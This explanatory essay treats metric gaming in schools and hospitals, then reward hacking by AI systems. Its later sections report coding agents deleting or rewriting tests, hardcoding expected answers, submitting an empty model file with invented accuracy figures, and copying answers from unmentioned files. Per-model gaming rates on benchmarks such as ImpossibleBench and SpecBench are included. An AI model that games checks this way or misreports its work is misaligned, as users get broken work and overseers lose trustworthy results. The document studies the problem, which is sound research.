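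Schools can also choose which pupils to help. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and three pupils stand at 20, 58 and 90. A few hours of tuition might raise any of them by 5 points, but only helping the pupil at 58 would add a pass. *Left Behind By Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2007) reports the pattern we would expect if schools focused on pupils near the pass mark. After Chicago's 1996 reform, and again after a federal law introduced similar targets in 2002, scores rose among the city's fifth-graders in the middle of the range. The weakest pupils did no better, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. The middle pupils may really have learned more, but the pass rate is a misleading summary of how the school served everyone.

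Schools can also raise their scores by leaving weak pupils out of the count. Jacob found that Chicago schools placed more children in special education and made more children repeat a year before they reached the grades with high-stakes tests.

Some teachers changed pupils' answers. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* lists other methods, such as telling pupils the answers during the test or getting the paper in advance. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) estimates that serious cheating by teachers or administrators happened in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year.

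Jacob and Levitt detected teacher cheating by combining two signs. The first was a class whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, since pupils would keep a real gain when they moved to their next teacher. The second was a strange pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry may fill in the same run of correct answers on many pupils' sheets, so Jacob and Levitt looked for identical blocks of answers in one classroom. They also looked for pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

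Either sign can have an innocent cause. An excellent teacher may produce a large jump in scores, and a class that has just practised one topic may answer a block of questions alike. But in honest classrooms there is little reason for the two signs to occur together. Jacob and Levitt worked out how many classrooms would show both by coincidence and attributed the excess to cheating. Their method misses careful cheats, so the estimate is a minimum.

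The city then let Jacob and Levitt test the method, an experiment they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). In spring 2002, more than 100 classrooms sat a second, closely supervised test. The researchers chose some because the method marked them as likely cheats, some because they had made large gains without suspicious answers, and some at random. Scores in the suspected classrooms fell by an average of more than a year's progress. The classrooms with large but unsuspicious gains kept them, and so did those chosen at random.

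This retest was an audit test that gave the same pupils the same content only a few weeks later, so neither a different syllabus nor forgetting can explain why one group's scores collapsed and the others' did not. It also cleared some excellent teachers whom a crude rule against large gains would have accused. But it could detect only false marks. A class drilled in the test's format would have kept its gains on the retest.

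Fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected the amount of cheating, which suggests that many of the people involved were weighing up the rewards. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* mentions merit payments of up to $25,000 for teachers at improving schools in California, and says that in some other states the whole staff of a failing school had to reapply for their jobs.

### Paying teachers by results in Kenya and India

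The American studies compare scores before and after a reform, so other changes at the same time could explain part of the result. Two randomised trials avoid this problem. In both, researchers randomly chose which schools' teachers could earn bonuses, then gave pupils extra tests that did not count towards the bonuses.

| | Kenya | India |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with and without rewards | 50 and 50 | 200 and 100 |
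| Typical teacher absence | about 20% | about 25% |
| Form of the reward | prizes for the best and most improved schools | cash for each point of improvement |
| Size of the reward | 21–43% of a month's salary for winners | about 3% of a year's salary on average |
| Effect on rewarded tests after two years | +0.14 | +0.27 in mathematics, +0.17 in language |
| Unrewarded tests | −0.02 on a separate exam | higher scores in science and social studies |

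*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports the Kenyan trial, which ran in 1998 and 1999. A Dutch charity offered teachers prizes such as suits, tea sets and bed linen, based on their school's results in the government's district exams. To keep schools from excluding weak pupils, the charity counted everyone enrolled at the start. A pupil who missed the exams got 15 out of 100 in each of six subjects and zero in English.

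The safeguard worked, but it also created an easy way to raise the score. Missing pupils were assigned about 13 marks on average, while pupils who sat the exams averaged 38. Persuading one more pupil to sit the exams therefore raised that pupil's contribution by about 25 marks, just over two standard deviations, even if the pupil had learned nothing. Many families had been skipping the exams because of the fee, which was about two dollars.

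By the second year, the average score on the prize formula was 0.215 standard deviations higher in the schools with prizes. Glewwe and colleagues split this into two parts:

gain from turning up = 0.070 more pupils sitting × 2.06 = 0.144

gain from better marks = 0.59 of pupils sitting × 1.66 marks ÷ 12.2 = 0.080

Here 2.06 is the 25 marks expressed in standard deviations, and 12.2 is the standard deviation in marks. The parts add up to 0.224, close to the measured total, so nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from more pupils sitting the exam. The dropout rate didn't change. Getting more enrolled children to sit the exam may have helped some of them, since the results decided who went on to secondary school, but most people wouldn't call that better teaching.

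The charity had also set its own exam, with no prizes attached. In the first year, when both exams were multiple choice, the estimated effect of the prizes was about 0.05 standard deviations on each. In the second year, when the charity's exam was mostly fill-in-the-blank, the effect was 0.14 on the government exam and −0.02 on the charity's. Pupils in the prize schools also improved more on multiple-choice questions than on other kinds, which fits the idea that they had learned techniques such as guessing instead of leaving a question unanswered.

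Glewwe and colleagues caution that the difference between the two second-year effects was not statistically significant. The effect on the charity's exam could have been anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.11, so pupils might have learned a little. However, the teachers' behaviour makes large hidden gains unlikely. They were no more likely to come to school or set homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions. Three-quarters said they had increased homework because of the prizes, although their pupils' reports did not support this.

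A year after the prizes ended, scores on the prize formula were again level with those in the comparison schools. This may not be further evidence of shallow learning, because the effects of almost every educational programme fade once it stops, as *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) points out.

Their own trial took place in rural primary schools in Andhra Pradesh, India. In half of the schools with bonuses, each teacher's bonus depended on the scores of that teacher's own pupils, and in the other half on those of the whole school. The bonus paid 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement in average scores, beyond the first 5 points in the first year. Since every pupil affected the average, teachers had no reason to concentrate on those near a pass mark. A pupil who missed the final test was counted as having made no progress in the first year, and as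 having dropped 5 points in the second.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman also made cheating hard. Teams of outsiders ran the tests, checked who was taking them and took the papers away the same day for marking. Few questions came up twice. About 30% were "conceptual", meaning they tested a familiar skill in a form pupils would not have seen in their textbooks.

After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, averaged over mathematics and language. An earlier version of *Teacher Performance Pay* reports that they did better on both conceptual and routine questions. They also scored higher in science and social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus. The bonuses raised scores more than giving other schools an extra teacher or a grant for materials, which cost more and raised scores by about 0.09 standard deviations.

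Teachers in Chicago neglected science to make time for mathematics. The science and social studies results indicate that teachers here didn't, but those results can't confirm that pupils learned more mathematics, which is what an audit test usually checks. The conceptual questions are a closer check on the mathematics scores, though they were part of the same rewarded tests. Neither check is quite as independent as the charity's exam in Kenya, but a gain in scores without any learning would be unlikely to pass both.

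The gains also lasted as long as teachers kept earning the bonuses. *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2012) followed some schools for five years. Pupils who spent their whole primary schooling under individual bonuses finished 0.54 standard deviations ahead in mathematics and 0.52 ahead in science.

### Why skill grew in some places

Muralidharan and Sundararaman offer two reasons why bonuses might work well in India, both based on the economists' model of an agent with several tasks. First, teachers were doing so little that a bonus could increase their total effort instead of only shifting it between tasks. About a quarter of Indian teachers were absent on any given day, and fewer than half were teaching. Second, good teaching in India may look much like exam preparation, so pupils would lose little if teachers shifted towards it.

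The first reason can't be enough by itself, because Kenyan teachers were absent nearly as often as Indian teachers. Attendance did not improve in either country. Indian teachers earned their bonuses by teaching more, and more effectively, when they were at school.

A more convincing difference is how easily teachers could raise scores without teaching. In Kenya, a school could climb the rankings by getting pupils to turn up and showing them how to tackle multiple-choice questions. In Andhra Pradesh, about a fifth of the pupils took no test at the end of the second year, but the share was much the same with and without bonuses, so teachers had not earned their bonuses by getting more pupils to turn up. Many of the questions were unfamiliar and outsiders held the papers, so teachers had few ways to earn the money apart from teaching. The reward was also more certain in India, where every teacher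 could earn something from each further point of improvement, while 26 of the 50 Kenyan schools got no prize.

This remains an interpretation, since the two trials differed in country, decade, curriculum and much else. A better test would vary only the formula. *Pay by Design* reports such a test in western China, where researchers randomly assigned teachers to contests based on one of three measures: their class's average score at the end of the year, its average gain, or "pay-for-percentile". Pay-for-percentile rewards a teacher according to how each pupil compares with others who started at a similar level, so progress by a weak pupil counts as much as progress by a strong one. Pupils learned most under this scheme, even though it was the hardest to explain.

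Even a well-designed bonus scheme for teachers may not improve learning. Muralidharan and Sundararaman mention two American trials, in New York and Tennessee, in which bonuses had no effect on what pupils learned. Bonuses may make less difference where teachers already turn up and teach.

In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), Deming, Cohodes and colleagues followed Texas high school students from the 1990s into adulthood. The state rated each school by its pass rate, and the rate needed for a given rating rose every year. A school could therefore be safe one year and at risk of a low rating the next, which let the researchers compare neighbouring year groups at the same school.

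When a school risked the lowest rating, its pupils did better on the state's mathematics test. They later took more mathematics, were more likely to finish a four-year degree, and earned about 1% more at age 25. When a school was close to earning one of the higher ratings, its pupils overall gained nothing, and those with low scores ended up with less education and lower earnings. These schools had apparently found it easier to exempt weak pupils from the test, by placing them in special education, than to teach them enough to pass.

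Earnings are a useful check because teachers in 1995 could not coach pupils for what they would earn in 2005, though employers may pay for the qualification and not the skill. These pupils took the same state test that Klein and colleagues studied, in the decade when they found its scores rising several times faster than NAEP scores, so inflated scores can evidently accompany real benefits. Whether pupils gained depended on what was easiest for their school. A school at risk of the lowest rating had too many failing pupils to hide them all, while a school near the top had few enough to hide.

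Neal (2011), in *The Design of Performance Pay in Education*, recommends using separate tests to set teachers' pay and to measure what pupils have learned. Officials would base pay on tests whose format and content keep changing, which makes coaching harder, and measure learning with tests that carry no stakes. Klein and colleagues make a similar proposal. Developers of AI systems follow the same principle when they check a coding agent's work with tests the agent had no access to.

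### Waiting times in English hospitals

Hospitals are a test of whether these lessons apply outside schools. In the early 2000s, the English government set strict limits on how long patients could wait for planned operations and in emergency departments. Under this policy, which critics called "targets and terror", the government published a rating for every hospital, and managers of the worst-rated hospitals could lose their jobs.

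Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, agreed that reported waiting times had improved dramatically but collected many examples of gaming. Emergency departments had to deal with each patient within four hours of arrival, and some kept patients waiting outside in ambulances until they were confident of meeting the limit. Ambulance services had to reach most life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and some recorded a suspicious number of responses just under that time. An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new patients by cancelling follow-up appointments, and at least 25 people lost some of their sight because of the delays.

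Bevan and Hood complained mainly that the government had hardly looked for such behaviour. Hospitals supplied the figures that determined their own ratings, and nobody systematically audited those figures, so it was impossible to say how much of the reported improvement was real.

Scotland had a similar health service to England's but did not adopt the same regime of ratings and dismissals, so it could serve as a comparison group. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, found that the targets shortened waits for planned treatment in England. They also looked for damage to less closely watched care and to patients' health when they left hospital, and found none.

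Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, studied the four-hour limit in emergency departments. They listed the harms critics had predicted, such as rushed treatment or neglect of other patients, and worked out how each would show up in hospital records. They found that waiting times had fallen dramatically and saw no evidence of any of the predicted harms.

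The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A few hospitals can behave disgracefully while the average hospital improves, and 25 patients in Bristol would barely change national statistics. A collection of bad cases also can't show how common such cases are. Scotland is the only comparison group, so anything else that changed in only one of the two countries could have affected the results.

If the hospital targets did mostly work, part of the reason may be that waiting time is close to the goal itself. A pupil can do well on a reading test without reading much better, whereas a patient who waits three hours instead of eight has received much of what the target was meant to achieve. Hospital managers could still falsify the record or shorten the measured waits at other patients' expense, but they had no equivalent of coaching, which raises test scores without cheating and without improving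 the skill being tested.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) found clear signs that the four-hour limit changed doctors' behaviour. An unusually large number of patients left emergency departments just before the limit. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more people to wards, which cost money and in some cases probably served mainly to meet the limit. Yet the affected patients waited about 20 minutes less, and their death rate fell by 14%. Gruber and colleagues compared patients with different conditions and hospitals with different levels of crowding, and concluded that the shorter waits, more than the extra admissions, had saved lives.

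## Collected cases: machine examples and famous human stories

Researchers studying schools and hospitals could compare thousands of pupils or patients. For machines, the best-known evidence is a set of stories about individual programs, mostly small simulated agents from before 2020. People still retell these stories, often without the details that make them informative.

### Five machines and their scores

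*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a reinforcement learning agent that OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but none for progressing round the course or finishing the race. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

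Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward, which designers add along the way to make a task easier to learn. In OpenAI's account, the points were the game's own score, so the mistake was to trust somebody else's score without checking what it rewarded.

Krakovna and colleagues trace the Lego robot to a 2017 paper by Popov and colleagues, *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. The reward depended only on the height of the red brick's bottom face after the robot let go. If the two bricks are the same size, flipping the red one raises that face as much as stacking it on the blue one does, and flipping was much easier. The reward also needed to require that the red brick's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue brick.

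A simulated hand was trained to grasp an object using a reward model instead of a written formula. The model learned to predict people's judgements of how well the hand was doing. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding it. People couldn't tell from that camera angle whether the hand was touching anything, so their judgements didn't take this into account. Krakovna and colleagues credit the example to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, credit OpenAI's blog post about the same research.

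*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from 1997, when the software researcher Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to write programs that control the brakes on a cable that catches landing aircraft. A good program would stop the aircraft without straining the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected slow progress, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. The programs braked so violently that the force became too large for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Zero force was scored as no strain, so terrible braking got a perfect score. The scoring did not include a check that the simulator's numbers were physically possible.

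This story is less well documented than the boat race. The article that Lehman and colleagues cite, Feldt's *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998), never mentions an overflow. It describes a runway rather than the aircraft carrier of the later account, and even the best of its 80 programs failed 392 of 10,000 tests. Feldt's doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), concludes that the task was too hard for the algorithm.

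These differences don't contradict the story, because Feldt could have fixed the simulator before the runs he published. The 1998 article does warn that the software used to evaluate programs must be free of errors. Feldt also co-wrote the collection, so the account is first-hand, though it describes events from two decades earlier. Lehman and colleagues call the fault a floating-point overflow in which large numbers roll over to zero. That detail is doubtful, because floating-point numbers normally overflow to infinity, while integers wrap round.

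The fifth machine, GenProg, repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. Lehman and colleagues take the case from a 2013 paper by Westley Weimer. Researchers gave GenProg a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. The tests should also have checked that the output contained the original numbers. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers in a set of files. One evolved program deleted the files, after which it and its competitors received perfect scores.

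### When the repair has a loophole too

A designer who spots a loophole can rewrite the score, but the new score may have a loophole too. Lehman and colleagues report that Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that jumped, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some creatures grew into tall towers. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some very tall creatures now scored nearly ten times as well, which looked like a breakthrough until Krcah watched them topple head first and swing their feet into the air.

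Charles Ofria's case is more troubling because the loophole was in a test meant to prevent the unwanted behavior. Ofria was studying simulated organisms that copy themselves, and he wanted to keep them from evolving faster copying. After every mutation, he measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

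Ofria made the test inputs match those of the normal environment. Organisms then evolved that randomly performed or skipped the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test and copied themselves faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates in the normal environment. His test resembled an audit test, but because it decided which organisms survived, it was another score that could be gamed.

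### How researchers collected the cases

Victoria Krakovna compiled *Specification gaming examples in AI* from several existing lists and added a form for anyone to submit cases. By April 2020 the list had about 60 examples. A story that appears on several lists may come from a single report, because the lists draw on one another.

Lehman and colleagues used mailing lists for digital evolution researchers to ask for stories. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 stories for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author. Besides cases of gaming, the collection includes solutions that were better than the researchers expected and solutions that resemble those found in nature.

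Neither collection can show how often gaming happens. Researchers whose systems behaved as intended had no story to send, so 90 stories could come from a thousand projects or a hundred thousand. The collections may also miss most of the cases that did occur. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually treat such behaviour as a nuisance, fix the bug and publish only the final, successful experiment. They still conclude from the number and variety of the stories that surprises are common. That may well be true, but confirming it would require something like the survey of researchers they propose.

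The collections are better evidence of what can go wrong. One well-described case proves that a kind of gaming is possible, and a designer can use the list to look for similar faults. Feldt (1999) suggested in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* that, before building the real system, engineers could similarly use the failures of evolved programs to find requirements that were hard to meet or badly stated.

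### Cobras and nails

Two human stories often accompany the machine cases, and both have weaker support than the boat race. In the first, the British authorities in Delhi paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. When the authorities found out and stopped paying, the breeders released their worthless snakes, leaving the city with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert made the story famous by naming a book after it, *Der Kobra-Effekt* (2001).

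Popular versions of the cobra story seldom give a date, name an official or cite a document from the time. British authorities in India paid rewards for dead venomous snakes in the nineteenth century, so the bounty is plausible. But the story also depends on people breeding snakes and then releasing them in large numbers, and there is little evidence for either.

A similar episode in Hanoi is much better documented. In *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* (2003), the historian Michael Vann describes how the French colonial government paid for rats' tails in 1902. Officials began to see live rats without tails and discovered that people were raising rats for the bounty.

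In the nail story, a Soviet factory makes tiny, useless nails when planners set a target for the number of nails, and a few enormous ones when they set a target by weight. Most versions don't include the factory's name. The best-known source is a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, in which a single gigantic nail fulfils the plan. The cartoon is good evidence that readers recognised the problem, but not that any factory made such a nail.

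There is more evidence for less extreme versions of the story. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because planners counted output in tons. His complaint doesn't prove that factories did this, but it is consistent with the studies of Soviet quotas that Campbell cited.

### Do more capable agents game more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) investigated whether gaming gets worse as machines improve, which a list of cases can't show. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations, trained agents on those rewards, and measured the true reward separately. Their main experiment varied the size of the agents' neural networks, with the largest between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest.

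| Simulation | Fault in the reward | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too small a penalty for acceleration | no |
| Traffic | too small a penalty for changing lanes | yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | average speed replaces commuting time | yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | speed counts only near the merge | yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | too little weight on health | no |
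| Epidemic | political cost left out | yes, suddenly |
| Atari game | too little weight on smooth movement | no |
| Atari game | penalty for shooting added | no |
| Blood sugar | health risk replaces cost of treatment | yes |

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars that were trying to join a busy road, and it was scored on the average speed of all the cars. Agents with smaller networks let the cars merge, but those with larger networks stopped them on the slip road so that traffic on the main road didn't have to slow down. Suppose there are 20 cars on the main road and one waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 25 metres a second. If it stops, the other 20 continue at 30 and the average over all 21 is 28.6, so stopping scores higher even though the waiting car never joins the road.

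The sudden changes matter because a designer who tested only smaller networks would not have seen the problem. Checking whether the two rewards usually rise together would not have helped much either, because they were positively correlated in most of the simulations, even when training on the faulty reward lowered the true one. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent, but every method did little better than chance on at least one task.

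Of the five failures, the three traffic cases are more convincing than the other two, which depend on what one counts as the true goal. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions without visible illness may be unpopular. In the blood-sugar simulation, larger networks reduced patients' risk further but used so much insulin that treatment cost more. The researchers had chosen cost as the true goal, but many patients would prefer the lower risk even at a higher cost.

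The results also depend on what makes an agent more capable. In the Atari game, when the reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but with longer training the true reward rose at first and then fell.

### How far to pursue a learned reward

Gao and colleagues studied reward models, which developers use to train language models. As with the grasping hand, a reward model learns to predict people's judgements, in this case which of two answers they prefer. Finding out when real quality starts to fall would take a huge number of further judgements from people. To avoid that expense, Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model.

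The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Gao and colleagues used it to judge 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its judgements. They then used the smaller models as the score and the gold model as the measure of true quality.

They pursued the score in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, and simple formulas described the curves:

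best-of-*n*: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original language model. α reflects how much the score helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so it grows slowly as *n* increases. The table uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve.

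| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

The best-of-*n* formula peaks at d = α/2β, where its slope is zero. If the formulas hold that far, the gain falls to zero at twice that distance for best-of-*n*, and for reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times the distance of its own peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using runs with up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions on a run with up to 60,000.

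Random errors that follow a bell curve can't explain the fall because they shrink the gain in quality without reversing it, as with the employer choosing among typists. Gao and colleagues think the reward models fail on answers unlike those they were trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

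Reward models held up better when they were larger or learned from more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that behaviour, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

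The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect from the traffic simulations. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The gap between its predicted and gold scores was about the same too. The two results are compatible, because Pan and colleagues' larger networks failed by finding a different strategy, such as blocking the slip road, and Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model. Together, the results suggest that greater capability can make gaming worse but doesn't always.

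The main weakness of Gao and colleagues' design is that the gold model stands in for human judges, so the design can't show what happens when people themselves prefer answers that only look good, which was the problem with the grasping hand.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later found a similar decline in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) adds a theoretical example in which the learned reward mixes what people really accept with an irrelevant feature that happened to go with it in the training data. Training on such a reward can lower the share of acceptable answers, even though the reward looked accurate before training.

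Other work suggests that the decline is easier to prevent. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with several reward models and gave little credit to answers on which the models disagreed. This almost eliminated the decline in best-of-*n* sampling, and also in reinforcement learning when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. An answer that exploits one model's error gains little if the other models don't share that error, but the method doesn't protect against errors that all the models make.

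## Language models and coding agents: experiments and audits

Developers can often score AI-written code with automated tests instead of human judges or a reward model. They use these tests to train language models and to compare them, so a way to pass without writing a working program can distort both the training and the published scores.

### How tests grade a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model combined with ordinary software called a harness. The model outputs a request, such as to open a file or run a program, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model makes no more requests. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains how developers turn public software projects into tasks for these agents. They pick a bug that programmers have already fixed and restore the project to its state before the fix. They give the agent those files and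 a description of the bug. When the agent finishes, they run tests that fail on the old version and pass on the fixed one. SWE-bench, one of the best-known benchmarks for coding agents, works this way.

Tests check only the cases that somebody thought to include. Suppose a program should recognise leap years, and the tests cover 1900, 2023 and 2024. One programmer stores the three right answers in a table. Another writes a rule that a leap year divides by 4 but not by 100. Both programs pass every test, and both get the year 2000 wrong, because years that divide by 400 are leap years. A test for 2000 would expose both programs, but someone would have to read the code to see that the first programmer gamed the tests and the second made an honest mistake.

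An agent can also pass tasks made from old bugs by copying the original fix, which may be online, in the model's training data, or in leftover records of the project's later history. Copying may satisfy a user who only wants the bug fixed, but it doesn't show whether the model can fix bugs itself, which is what a benchmark is supposed to measure.

### Ways to pass without solving the task

The crudest exploit is to delete or rewrite the tests. An agent can also leave the tests unchanged and write code that recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected answers, or make the comparison accept any output as correct. Some agents look for the answer in files that the grader has left accessible. When a task has several steps, an agent may skip the laborious ones and make up plausible results.

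In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), one agent had to train a statistical model and report its accuracy. The agent read the program that would check its work, worked out that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty model file along with invented accuracy figures. In its written reasoning, the agent described this as prioritizing a valid submission in limited time. About 72% of the exploits Thaman recorded came with an explicit rationale, which suggests that models often treat an exploit as ordinary problem-solving.

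### Tests that contradict the task

Judging whether each pass is honest takes a lot of work. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by making honest passes impossible. It takes bug fixes from SWE-bench and short, self-contained problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, and uses a language model to alter the tests so that they contradict the written task. In one version, a single test expects a wrong answer, such as 3 where the right answer is 2. In the other, the correct test stays and a second test requires a different result for the same input.

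Agents had instructions to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test. An agent that obeyed would never pass, so the pass rate directly measures gaming. Agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten attempts, with feedback after each failure.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the contradictory ones, o3 passed 49%, and all eight models averaged 38%. Models gamed the short problems far less, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of those with one wrong test. GPT-5 and o3 cheated using a mixture of methods, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which the instructions had explicitly forbidden.

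These rates come from tasks that agents could pass only by gaming. Thaman tested whether agents also take shortcuts when they could do the work honestly. Each agent had to process data, search records, reconstruct files or speed up a program, sometimes in chains where each step used the result of the previous one. The shortcuts were ones that might turn up in practice. In one task, the answers were in a file not mentioned in the instructions, and o3 found and copied them in two steps, while an honest solution would have taken about eight.

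Exploit rates for the 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. If every link in a chain counts as a task, each model faced 180 tasks, and 13.9% would be 25 of them. A model with no exploits in 180 tasks could still have a true rate of up to about 2%. The rates are much lower than on the impossible tasks, as expected when honest work can succeed, but the two experiments mostly tested different models.

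### Gaming outside programming

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* extends the question beyond software. It uses eight settings, five of which involve no programming.

| Setting | What counted as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | giving angry customers the link for rating the service less often than friendly ones |
| Email assistant | telling the user to ignore an email that recommends a rival assistant |
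| Sales | recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | picking a wrong answer after learning that it earns the most points |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | choosing a bad action because it earns a high reward |
| Data entry | inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Short coding problems, easy and hard (two settings) | passing a test that expects a wrong answer |

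Every leading model gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

Two of the settings include a comparison that makes the results easier to interpret. An assistant might tell a user to ignore an email for many reasons, so the researchers also showed it a similar email recommending a new assistant for Slack, the workplace chat program, and counted only the difference between the two rates as gaming. The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret because a model told which answer will earn the most points might reasonably infer that the user wants that answer. The paper accepts that some settings may be ambiguous but notes that at least one model had a low rate in most of them.

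### Visible and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of tests for the same program, much as researchers in schools compared a rewarded test with an audit test. The agent could see one set and run it any number of times, but it never saw the other, held-out set. The 30 tasks ranged from a program that reads a common data format, about 1,500 lines long in the researchers' own version, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

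The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combined them. For a database, the visible tests checked separately that it could join two tables, group the results and filter the groups, while a held-out test might ask for all three at once. The written specification required these combinations, and the researchers' own version of each program passed both sets. Zhao and colleagues measured gaming as:

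gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but their results on the held-out tests varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Code had average gaps between visible and held-out scores of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under three methods of searching for a better program. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000, where at least one program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one. A line fitted to the 90th percentile of the gaps rises by 27 points for every tenfold increase in length, or about 50 points between the shortest and longest tasks, though individual results were scattered widely around it.

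Some of these programs were plainly hacks. One agent was asked to write a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, but instead produced 2,900 lines that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but much of it may be poor engineering, as when an agent builds each feature properly and then fails to make them work together. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which we would also expect if the gap partly measured ability. The comparison is good evidence that visible tests overstate how well a program works, but weaker evidence about how often agents exploit them.

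As agents spent more steps revising their programs, the typical gap stayed above zero and the largest gaps often grew. A developer who lets an agent keep revising after every visible test passes may therefore end up with a worse program.

### Training that rewards passing

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, so a model that passes some training tests by exploiting them will learn to exploit tests more often. Anthropic has said this partly explains why Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code tailored to particular tests.

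*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compares four pairs of open models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning that taught it to reason at length. The later model gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Most of this training used mathematics and programming problems, so habits learned there may have carried over to tasks such as customer service. But greater ability explains part of the increase, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the data-entry task to game it.

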